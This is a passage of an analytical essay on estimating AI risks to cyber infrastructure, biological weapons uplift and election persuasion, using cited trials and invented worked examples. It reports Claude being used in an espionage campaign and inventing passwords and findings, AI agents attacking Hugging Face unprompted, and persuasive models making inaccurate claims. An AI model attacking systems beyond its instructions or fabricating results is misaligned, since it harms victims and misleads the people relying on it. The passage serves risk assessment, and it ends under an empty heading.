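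Few of these numbers are firm for AI, so modellers can give each one a range. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws values from those ranges thousands of times to produce a spread of results. Modellers can also use a Bayesian network, in which the probability at one link depends on what happened at another, so the chance of getting past the defence can be higher for a state than for a teenager. Chin observes that people in AI emphasise such numbers less than people in finance, where a risk model is by definition mathematical.

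### Who attacks, and with which models

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and the organisations around it in the 12 months to May 2026, according to Telecompaper's *NCSC warns hostile states are increasing attacks on critical infrastructure*. About three-quarters had links to hostile states. Around 150 incidents a year is therefore a starting figure for the actor link, but a state that steals documents from a power company may not want to shut it down.

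NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges that AI is unlikely to change hostile actors' goals but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. If so, an assessor can mostly keep the existing list of actors and record AI's effect at later links in the chain. AI does add some actors, though. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a low-skilled attacker who used several commercial AI services in February 2026 to launch a widespread attack. Occasionally there may be no human attacker, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to.

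An attacker's access to a model depends on who controls it. In September 2025 Anthropic caught what it believes is a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude for espionage. It spent ten days mapping the operation and banned the group's accounts as it found them. A company can't ban attackers from using a model that anyone can download. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* reports that Russian hackers have been adapting and retraining such models for their own needs. Access controls at the leading companies therefore seem more likely to delay attackers than to stop them, and how long depends on how quickly downloadable models catch up with those companies' models.

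### What models can do in tests

The AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models self-contained tasks, such as finding a weakness in a system and exploiting it, and rates each task by the time a human expert would need. It then estimates the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 revised the figure to 4.7 months. Over a year, the length would grow 2.8-fold at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they marked the start of a faster one.

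These estimates have weaknesses. AISI timed experts on little more than a third of the tasks and relied on experts' guesses of how long the others would take. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the suite can hardly show where the model would start to fail. AISI also limits how much text a model may process on each task, which makes models comparable over time but understates what the newest ones can do.

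AISI runs a more realistic test on simulated company networks, which it calls cyber ranges. One range, "The Last Ones", requires a 32-step attack. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it. A later version of the same model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The later Mythos was also the first model to complete the other range, "Cooling Tower", succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts is a small sample, so six successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere between about 26% and 88%.

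The networks in these tests are small and undefended, and the model starts with access to them. The results are therefore evidence about the capability link, but only for the part of an attack that follows the break-in. GAO found no widely accepted criteria for judging what generative AI can do in attack or defence, so there is no agreed way to compare these results with others. The AISI figures also date from May 2026. By December, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that newer models had changed the risk for every organisation.

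### What attackers have done with AI

The espionage campaign of September 2025 is the best public evidence from real networks. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful. People chose the targets and approved the main decisions. Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, at a speed no human team could match. The group mostly used ordinary security-testing tools, so its advantage came from using an AI system to run them.

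Claude also made things up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully automatic attacks. The obstacle may be shrinking, since the models of late 2026 are much stronger.

This case is evidence for the defence link because it shows that an AI agent can get through real protection, which AISI's undefended ranges cannot show. It is much weaker evidence of how often agents succeed. If the handful of successful intrusions was five, the success rate was about 17%, but the group presumably picked targets it thought it could enter, and nobody knows how it would have done without Claude. The case provides no evidence for the damage links, because the group was after information. Anthropic's account is hard to check because it names none of the victims, and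 the company can see only attacks that use its own models.

GAO adds two cases from 2026. In February, a low-skilled attacker used AI to help try many devices and got into several with stolen passwords. Those devices were already poorly secured, with weak passwords and no second login check. In June, investigators found that attackers had set AI agents to test malicious software against different security products and report which techniques worked. Attackers can use such a tool to keep adjusting to the defence, so any figure for how many attacks a product stops may soon be out of date.

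### Counting serious incidents

Official counts show how many attacks become a national concern. The NCSC's figures for the past two reporting years are as follows.

| Year to 31 August | Reports received | Incidents needing NCSC support | Nationally significant incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1,727 | 429 | 204 |
| 2026 | 1,831 | 337 | 80 |

The 2025 figures come from Infosecurity Magazine's *UK* (2025) and the 2026 figures from ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. Nationally significant incidents more than doubled in 2025, from 89 to 204. In 2026 they fell by 61%, although reports rose by 6%. AI models improved throughout, so the count alone cannot show that AI caused the rise or that the danger is now receding.

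The most serious incidents are rarer still. Of the 429 that the UK's NCSC handled in 2025, 18 could have seriously affected essential services, according to Security on Screen's *UK experiencing four ‘nationally significant’ cyber attacks every week*. *Quarter One sees significant cyber incidents* (2026), from New Zealand's NCSC, reports three "highly significant" incidents in the first three months of the year, the first since 2021–22. With numbers this small, the three incidents could be the start of a trend or due to chance.

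The records are more useful for understanding how attackers get in. ITPro reports that 88% of incidents at large British organisations began in one of four ways, including phishing, in which a message tricks someone into giving away a password, and the misuse of valid accounts. Even state hackers often got in through flaws for which victims had not applied an existing fix in time, according to techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* (2026). Known remedies could therefore strengthen the defence link considerably.

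An assessor who reads official forecasts literally can also use them to fill in a link. The NCSC uses a fixed scale of words for likelihood, on which "highly likely" means roughly 80–90%. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure* reports that the agency considers it "highly likely" that criminals will use AI-powered malicious software against British power stations, airports and hospitals by 2028. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* gives the same forecast as "likely", which on the scale would mean only about 55–75%. Both versions forecast only that attacks will occur, so the forecast would come true even if defenders stopped every one.

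### An example with invented numbers

None of this evidence gives a probability for a national outage, so the following figures are invented to show the arithmetic. Suppose attackers make 1,000 serious attempts a year on a country's infrastructure, 1% of the attempts reach critical systems, and 1% of those cause a national outage. The expected number of outages is 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.1 a year. Each attempt has a 0.01% chance of causing one, so the chance of at least one outage in a year is 1 − 0.9999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 10%.

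| Invented case | Attempts a year | Reach critical systems | Of those, cause an outage | Expected outages a year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 1% | 1% | 0.1 | 10% |
| AI doubles the attempts and the first rate | 2,000 | 2% | 1% | 0.4 | 33% |
| Better defence then halves the last rate | 2,000 | 2% | 0.5% | 0.2 | 18% |

In this example, AI doubles two of the three numbers, and expected outages quadruple because they are the product of all three. For the same reason, halving any one of the numbers halves the expected outages, so a government can work on whichever is cheapest to reduce.

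These results are less certain than they look. Suppose each of the two 1% rates at the starting point could equally be 0.3%, 1% or 3%. Across the nine possible combinations, the chance of an outage ranges from under 1% to 59%. The average is 16%, well above the 10% we got from the middle values, because the high combinations raise the average by more than the low ones reduce it. An assessor who uses a single best guess for each link can therefore understate the risk even if every guess is sound.

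### Whether AI favours attackers or defenders

A model that finds a flaw in a program can help the program's developer fix it or a criminal exploit it, as New Zealand's NCSC points out in *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, said it expected AI to reshape both attack and defence, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026). People disagree about whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

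Defenders have a head start because a software maker can use AI to search its own code before anyone outside has seen it. One repair then protects every customer who installs it. There is some evidence that this works. techUK reports that the NCSC's Project DROMOS used advanced AI to examine government code and found hundreds of potential flaws in its pilot alone. These flaws were not confirmed, but the same list would have been useful to attackers. techUK also notes that none of the AI use the NCSC observed in real attacks enabled a new class of attack. If AI mostly speeds up old methods, existing protections such as a second login check still work.

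Those who think AI will help attackers more than defenders argue that finding a flaw does not fix it. Someone has to write a patch, and every organisation that uses the software has to install it. Tech Monitor reported in 2025 that attackers were already exploiting flaws soon after disclosure and that the NCSC expected AI to shorten the delay. The agency also thinks attackers will probably use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale by 2028, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. Much of that technology runs essential services. Experts told American lawmakers that the water sector was inadequately prepared, according to E&E News' *AI-fueled cyberattacks threaten water sector, experts say*.

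The risk from a software flaw depends heavily on how long users take to install the repair, or patch. In an invented example, a software maker takes 30 days to repair a flaw and then publishes the patch, which also reveals where the flaw was. Attackers need 20 days after publication to build an attack, and a hospital needs 60 days to install the patch, so the attackers have 40 days to get in. With AI helping both the maker and the attackers, the maker publishes after 5 days and the attackers need only 2 days after that. The hospital still needs 60 days, because it has to test each update and can't switch off its scanners at any time, so the attackers now have 58 days to get in. The maker's speed does help against anyone who found the flaw independently, because they have 25 fewer days to use it before a patch exists. But only faster installation would reduce the hospital's exposure after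 publication.

So whether AI favours attackers or defenders probably depends on the defender. It should favour a bank or large software company that can install patches within a day or two, but in the near term it should favour the attackers of a hospital or waterworks with old equipment and no spare staff. The NCSC similarly judges that well-resourced organisations will gain most from AI in defence, while others become more attractive targets. An assessor should therefore find out how long organisations in each sector take to patch, rather than assume the same balance between attack and defence across the country. Faster patching won't be enough everywhere, because some old systems cannot be updated. The NCSC's long-term solution is technology designed to rule out whole classes of flaw.

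### How a pathway can mislead

In the worked example we multiplied the rates as if they were independent, but they rarely are. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 attempts come from a capable state and 900 from criminals. The state reaches critical systems 8 times and the criminals twice, which is 1% overall, as before. Once inside, the state would cause an outage 5.5% of the time and the criminals 0.5%, which also averages 1% over all 1,000 attempts. But most of the successful intrusions are the state's, so the expected number of outages is 8 × 0.055 + 2 × 0.005 = 0.45 a year. The chance of at least one is about 36%, compared with 10% from the simple multiplication. AI can also make the rates rise together, because a better model may help an attacker at every stage.

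Another mistake is to use a result from an undefended test range as the figure for real attacks. If someone replaced the 1% chance of reaching critical systems with the 60% that Mythos Preview achieved on "The Last Ones", the example would predict six national outages a year, far more than any country experiences. The opposite mistake is to dismiss test ranges because nobody defends them. AISI thinks the newest models would have done even better if they had been allowed to use more text, and it is adding active defences to its tests. Until those results arrive, the estimate for the defence link should be a wide interval.

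Knock-on effects are usually the least developed link in the chain. Chin classes cyber offence as a linear risk, meaning that causes lead directly to effects, and reserves "non-linear" for cascades and feedback loops. The linear label suits an attack on one company but not an attack on the power supply, because nearly everything else depends on it. Suppose an outage causes £200 million of direct damage, and one outage in ten also brings down water and card payments at a further cost of £5 billion. The average cost is then £700 million, and an assessor who counts only direct damage misses more than two-thirds of it.

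Accidents can provide some of the missing evidence. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines and hospitals in several countries, which had little in common except that supplier, had to cancel flights and appointments.

A common supplier also changes how harm is spread over time. Suppose a country expects 0.1 regional blackouts a year from cyberattacks. If the blackouts happen separately, there will be one about every ten years. If they can only result from a flaw in software that five regions share, the country might go 50 years without any and then have five on the same day. The expected number per year is the same, but a country with only enough emergency generators for one region will have none for the other four.

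## Measuring what AI adds to existing dangers, with biological weapons as the example

The invented power-grid example assumed that AI doubled both the number of attacks and the share that reached critical systems. A real assessment has to measure AI's uplift over the other means available. Biological weapons are the standard example because the danger is far older than AI. In 1763 a British commander plotted to infect Native Americans with smallpox, as Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* recounts. Successful attacks have been so rare since then that nobody can measure AI's effect from the historical record, so researchers have had to look for it by experiment.

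### Compared with what?

Suppose that 2% of untrained people can finish a piece of laboratory work with no help, 6% with internet search, 9% with last year's AI model and 10% with this year's. The uplift from this year's model depends on what it is compared with. In this invented example, it is 8 percentage points over no help, 4 over internet search and 1 over last year's model.

| Comparison | Change in success | Uplift | What it tells an assessor |
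|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 2% to 10% | 5 times | What all modern aids add together |
| Internet search | 6% to 10% | 1.7 times | What AI adds to what anyone could already do |
| Last year's model | 9% to 10% | 1.1 times | What releasing the new model adds |

A company could truthfully publish any of the three. For a national assessment, internet search is usually the fairest comparison, because an attacker would have it anyway. Comparing a model with its predecessor is appropriate when deciding whether to release it, but small increases accumulate. Ten releases that each raised the success rate by a tenth would together multiply it by 2.6, even though no single increase looked important at the time.

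A ratio alone can also mislead. An increase in the success rate from 0.06% to 0.1% is the same 1.7-fold uplift as an increase from 6% to 10%, but in the first case nearly everyone still fails. An assessor needs both success rates as well as the ratio.

### Help for novices and help for experts

Most people don't want to commit terrorism, as the researcher David Manheim points out in Transformer, and those who do rarely have the necessary skill in biology. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, fears that AI could make an attack more likely by giving that skill to malicious people of average ability, and that it could let people who already have the skill do more damage.

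Suppose a country faces 1,000 untrained attackers, each with a one-in-a-million chance of success in a year, and ten trained ones, each with a one-in-10,000 chance. Each group then has about a 0.1% chance of carrying out a successful attack that year. If a successful attack kills 1,000 people, the expected toll is two deaths a year. If AI made the untrained attackers five times as likely to succeed, the toll would rise to six. If AI instead let the trained attackers kill ten times as many people per attack, without changing anyone's chance of success, the toll would rise to 11, and a trial with untrained participants would not detect the increase.

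The evidence on larger harm comes mostly from legitimate science. *Scientists use AI to design new viruses for the first time* (Ozkan, 2026) reports that researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI trained on genomes to design viruses that infect bacteria. They made nearly 300 of the designs, and 16 worked. Because the viruses attack bacteria and were made by specialists with a laboratory, the result provides little evidence about what a novice could do. It may also be a smaller advance than the headlines suggested. In *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?*, eukaryote (2026), a blogger with some academic background in such viruses, compares the system to a language model that has trained on 134 copies of one poem and then produces a variation on it.

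### The trial of 153 novices

The review *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found that studies of the subject were often speculative or limited in their methods. A randomised trial is a stronger method because researchers assign people to groups by chance, so on average the groups differ only in whether they have AI.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report the largest such trial in a physical laboratory. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. Participants worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. One group of 76 had the internet with all AI tools blocked, including the AI summaries in search engines. The other 77 had the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen dangerous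 questions. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus, which together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to work out the methods for themselves, and the scientists who judged their samples did not know who had used AI.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the other group. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, gives the results for each task.

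| Task | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |

The clearest gain was in growing cells. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 62.5% of the others, a statistically significant difference. However, Hong and colleagues tested four tasks separately without adjusting for the number of tests, which makes one positive result more likely to be luck. They also found that the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps they tracked. These are far from 22 independent results, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has passed the first four.

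### What the interval allows and excludes

With so few successes, chance strongly affects the result. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead, at 7.8%. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the lower rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that AI made no difference.

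The researchers afterwards combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies the success rate at a typical task of this kind by 1.42. If the model's assumptions hold, there is a 95% chance that the true figure is between 0.74 and 2.62. For a task that 12% of people complete with the internet alone, the best estimate with AI is 17%, with a 95% range from 9% to 31%.

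So the interval is consistent with AI being a slight hindrance, having no effect or doubling success. A fivefold or tenfold gain is very unlikely, at least for novices using those models on those tasks. The statistical model gives an 85.5% chance that AI helps to some degree, which is suggestive but well short of the usual standard of proof.

The statistical model that produced the 1.42 estimate puts the uplift over the whole core sequence at only 1.32, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. Multiplying 1.42 by itself for the three core tasks would overstate this, giving nearly 3. The gains probably don't multiply because the same able people tend to succeed at all three tasks, and because AI brought no gain in completing the DNA task. The pooled estimate of 1.42 is also different from the raw ratio for the core sequence, which is 0.79 with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The interval for the pooled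 estimate also ends at 2.62, but this is a coincidence.

### Unskilled hands or bad advice

The result may have been weak because laboratory work depends on skills people learn by watching and doing. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Confidence in AI fell in the group using it and rose in the other group.

The other explanation is that the models gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examines the AI group's conversations and notebooks for the DNA task. In the original analysis, 56 people requested the right materials and only 12 of them succeeded, which suggested that poor manual skill was the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials and used those instead. Only 29 people made their last attempt with materials and a method that could have worked, so the success rate at the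 hands-on stage may have been as high as 41%.

If all 60 people who requested materials had received good advice and then succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have finished. That is 32% of the AI group, compared with 18% of the other group, an uplift of 1.8. This is probably an overestimate, because people who chose correctly may also have been better with their hands. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes and handle badly written questions better. On this evidence, I would not apply the 1.42 figure to current models, though nobody has yet shown what should replace it.

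The trial also differed from real life in ways that could bias its result in either direction. It supplied a working laboratory and the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. But it lasted only eight weeks, participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work for advice. In a post for METR (2026), one of the trial's authors says it is still unclear whether such trials overstate or understate AI's real-world effect.

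### Written tests and company thresholds

AI looks far more helpful in written tests. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about troubleshooting experiments. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, leading experts averaged 22% on the parts they took, novices with AI scored 28%, and the latest models scored between 55% and 61% on their own. Novices with AI did much worse than the models alone, so untrained users may not be getting the full benefit of a model's ability. The novices' score comes from a study by Scale Labs and its partners, in which people with AI consistently did better than people with only internet search, though none of them had to do any laboratory work.

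Models still have trouble with longer tasks, even those done on a computer. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reports that the British AI Security Institute found models had improved at answering biology questions but still had difficulty with complete design tasks.

Developers have nevertheless acted as though the danger were real. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google tightened their precautions because, according to Hindustan Times, they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training make biological weapons. OpenAI followed the same approach in November 2026, when it found that GPT-6.2 Astra meets its High threshold for biology and chemistry. OpenAI's 2025 framework sets that threshold at meaningful help for people with basic technical training, compared with the tools available in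 2021. Those tools are easier to improve on than the internet of 2025, and a company can reasonably take precautions before it has proof. An assessor should therefore treat "High" as a reason for safeguards, not as a probability of attack.

The evidence for experts comes only from written plans. In tests that Anthropic reported in 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates earned 64% of the available marks for their plans with AI and 37% with only the internet. No plan was fully workable. The 1.7-fold uplift is slightly above the trial's estimate for novices, but it compares marks for a document, and nobody knows how those marks translate into success in the laboratory.

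### From laboratory skill to an epidemic

For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists and 22 general forecasters to estimate the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people. The median specialist put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI models gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists at troubleshooting.

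Over ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic is about 3% at the lower rate (1 − 0.997<sup>10</sup>) and about 14% at the higher one (1 − 0.985<sup>10</sup>).

| Yearly risk | Chance over ten years | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% throughout | 3.0% | 1 in 34 |
| 0.3% for three years, then 1.5% | 10.8% | 1 in 9 |
| 1.5% throughout | 14.0% | 1 in 7 |

The forecasters gave figures only for 2028, so these results also assume that the risk stays constant within each period and that one year does not affect the next. Even so, they show why a seemingly small change in risk deserves attention. An annual risk of 1.5% means an expected toll of at least 1,500 deaths a year, compared with 300 at the lower rate.

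Part of the condition already seems to have been met, since Hindustan Times describes the latest scores on the virology test as equal to those of top human teams, but that does not justify raising the risk to 1.5%. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) describes the institute's later survey of 77 people about the novice trial. Their median estimate of the risk of a similar outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%. Among the 65 who answered a follow-up survey after learning the trial's results, it fell to 0.2%. This panel was different and included more general forecasters, and the event was defined somewhat more broadly, to include outbreaks costing $1 trillion. Still, the low figure suggests that people may raise their estimates more for an imagined test score than for a real one. The definition also covers laboratory accidents,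 so the 0.3% includes more than the risk of an attack.

Parry and colleagues also asked what a stronger trial result would mean. If 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without, the median risk of an outbreak would be 0.7%, about double. Risk rises less than laboratory success partly because an attack involves much more than laboratory work. Olvera's *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* illustrates this with a project of seven steps that each work half the time, which succeeds less than 1% of the time. It concludes that help with a few steps leaves the overall odds extremely low, which is right for a single attacker. But if AI raised three of the seven steps from 50% to 75%, the chance of success would more than triple, from 0.8% to 2.6%, and that increase matters to a government because it has to worry about everyone who might try.

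### Why the findings seem to clash

| Evidence | Who | Models | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Novices in a laboratory | Mid-2025 | All three core tasks | 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without |
| Scale Labs | Novices at a computer | Available by early 2026 | Answers to written questions | Consistently better with AI |
| Anthropic's tests | Biologists with doctorates | 2026 | Marks for written plans | 64% with AI, 37% without |
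| OpenAI's threshold | The company's judgement | GPT-6.2 Astra | Meaningful help, against the tools of 2021 | High |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 46 specialists | Hypothetical | Epidemic with 100,000 deaths | 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% |

All five rows could be correct at once. A novice can lose a week following a wrong answer that an expert would spot and follow up with a better question. A model can also be capable enough to worry its developer and still fail to get a beginner through eight weeks of laboratory work. The disagreement is about whether high scores on written tests lead to success in the laboratory. For novices in mid-2025, they mostly didn't. Since at least some of the failures came from bad advice that newer models avoid, an assessor in late 2026 should treat 2.6 as a likely ceiling for the old models and allow for a higher figure for current ones.

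### The experiments nobody has done

Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial with 2026 models by early December 2026, although Active Site intends to repeat its own. The 65 forecasters in the follow-up survey, who knew the 2025 results, gave a median forecast that 7% of the AI group would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat. Forecasters have a poor record on this question, however. The median forecast of the original 77 for the first trial was 27%.

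The delay comes partly from the method itself. The 2025 trial took a team of four more than a year, and developers released four leading models while it was running, according to METR. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) found the same problem in medicine, where the median randomised trial tested a model released 21 months earlier. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as some written tests, and its author proposes running one every six months to check whether the quicker tests can be trusted.

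A repeat should also be larger. If 6% of people succeed without AI, researchers would need about 280 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling to 12%, using the same kind of one-sided test. That is nearly four times as many people as in 2025. Testing easier intermediate tasks would require fewer people, but the results would tell us less about whether anyone could finish the whole job.

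There seems to be no public trial of trained biologists using AI in a laboratory, though they are best able to recognise a bad answer. Such a trial would be harder to run, because experts are hard to recruit and success at original research is hard to define. Chemical weapons have had even less attention. OpenAI assesses them together with biological ones, but the two require different skills, and a chemical agent cannot spread from person to person as an infection can. An assessor should give chemical weapons a separate entry and not reuse the 1.42 figure for them.

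Automation could eventually make a trial of people's practical laboratory skills less relevant. GPT-5 ran 36,000 experiments through a robotic laboratory and cut the cost of making a protein by 40%, according to Semafor's *AI bioterrorism risk on the rise, warns leading scientist*. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological-weapons project or made a dangerous organism unsupervised. If robots take over the steps at which novices failed in 2025, the risk will depend largely on who can place orders with these laboratories and whether anyone checks the orders.

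## Estimating effects on public opinion and elections

Assessors cannot check whether a fake video changed a vote in the way a scientist can check whether a novice has grown a virus. People vote in secret after seeing many other messages, and each election happens only once, so there is no electorate that went through the same campaign without the AI to compare against. Assessors therefore have to combine experiments, which measure persuasion well but in artificial conditions, with records of real campaigns, which show what people tried but rarely what effect it had.

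### Four mechanisms

Talk of "AI disinformation" usually runs together four mechanisms that need different evidence.

| Mechanism | Invented example | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion in conversation | A chatbot discusses immigration with a voter for ten minutes and answers each objection | Change in opinion, how long it lasts, how many voters have such conversations |
| Mass production of false content | One operator publishes 5,000 false articles a week | How many real people see and believe them |
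| Coordinated fake accounts | 300 accounts pose as local parents and attack the same candidate | The accounts' share of views, not of posts |
| Loss of trust in evidence | A minister calls a genuine recording of a bribe a deepfake, and people believe him | How often people reject genuine recordings |

Counting AI-made posts does not measure their effects on public opinion or elections well. *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem* (Columbia SIPA Institute of Global Politics, 2026) describes how generative AI has made synthetic content much easier to produce, but much of that content exists only to attract attention or rank high in searches.

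### What the persuasion experiments found

The best evidence is on persuasion through conversation. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults chat with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. They told each model which side to argue, and participants rated their agreement with that side on a 100-point scale before and after. The conversations raised agreement by an average of 9.4 points relative to people who had no such conversation. Talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, and 36–42% of the effect remained a month later.

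The experiments also showed which methods make a model more persuasive. Telling the model to use facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. Giving it information about the participant added less than half a point on average, which suggests that fears of AI tailoring its arguments to each voter are overdone, at least for now. Training mattered more. The researchers built a second model to pick the most persuasive of several possible replies, which raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, level with a version of GPT-4o. A company's safeguards therefore can't stop a determined campaign from using persuasive AI.

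Greater persuasiveness came with some loss of accuracy. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. The errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared leading AI models with skilled human persuaders. Participants did not know whether they were typing to a person or a machine. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition; four were world champions. The debaters chose the policy questions, prepared for about eight paid hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI was still more persuasive than the debaters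 and every other group.

| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

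The coaching, which let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, reduced the AI's lead slightly. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The advantage seems to come mostly from the volume of claims, and it may not carry over to a doorstep conversation or a televised debate, where nobody can take in 300 words at a time. Participants were also poor at noticing errors. Their suspicion that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner wrote was false.

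In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with AI increased the average gift by 21p. Canvassers from a firm that had fundraised for the charity for seven years increased it by 7p.

In September 2026 the researchers followed up with participants, five to ten months after their conversations. Among the 2,782 people who rated their opinions again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither effect on donations was still detectable. The researchers had preregistered the main experiments but not this follow-up. For a national assessment, the fall to 1.9 points matters more than the fact that the AI outperformed the debaters.

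An earlier study, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), found no such advantage for AI. It compared chatbots with videos that argued the same case. In the first experiment, each raised support for a pro-immigration policy by about 13 points immediately, and support was still about 5 points higher five weeks later. The results probably differ because the studies used different models and instructions. Chen and colleagues used older models and told them to listen and build rapport, which was less persuasive in the 2025 British experiments than simply telling the model to persuade. Their chatbots typically wrote fewer than 300 words in a whole conversation, about as many as the 2026 models wrote in one reply. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that seven newer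 models outperformed standard campaign advertisements.

Chen and colleagues found that a chatbot that admitted to being an AI was as persuasive as one that claimed to be human. A rule requiring chatbots to identify themselves would therefore probably not make them less persuasive, though it may be worth having for other reasons.

None of these experiments measured how anyone voted in a real election, and opinions are an uncertain guide to behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points, but it found no correlation between AI's effects on people's opinions and its effects on their actions. A 10-point change in opinion could therefore mean a larger or smaller change in votes.

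### From one conversation to a national result

Chen and colleagues point out that a message has to reach voters before they can accept it, and that most experiments measure only acceptance. Suppose that chatbots in a hypothetical country reach 2% of voters and shift opinion among them by 10 points, and that one third of the effect lasts until polling day. The national shift is 10 × 0.02 × 1/3, or just under 0.07 points, which is 20,000 people if there are 30 million voters. If they all move from one leading party to the other, the gap between the parties changes by 40,000 votes, because each person who switches subtracts a vote from one party and adds one to the other.

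Reaching even 2% would be hard for a campaign that has to recruit its own audience. Chen and colleagues ran an advertisement on Meta's platforms that offered people $1 to talk to a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages. If the response rate were the same and the lasting effect were 5 points, showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would win about 57,000 votes.

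They also estimate that persuading one voter costs $48–74 with a chatbot and $100 with ordinary video advertising. They deliberately favoured the chatbot in this comparison by assuming that its full effect would carry over from the experiment to real life but only 1% of the video's would, the lowest figure given by any of the 12 experts they consulted. At the experts' median of 14%, advertising would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. The study is therefore good evidence that chatbots are hard to use at scale, but not that they are cheaper than advertising.

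### When the effect could be large

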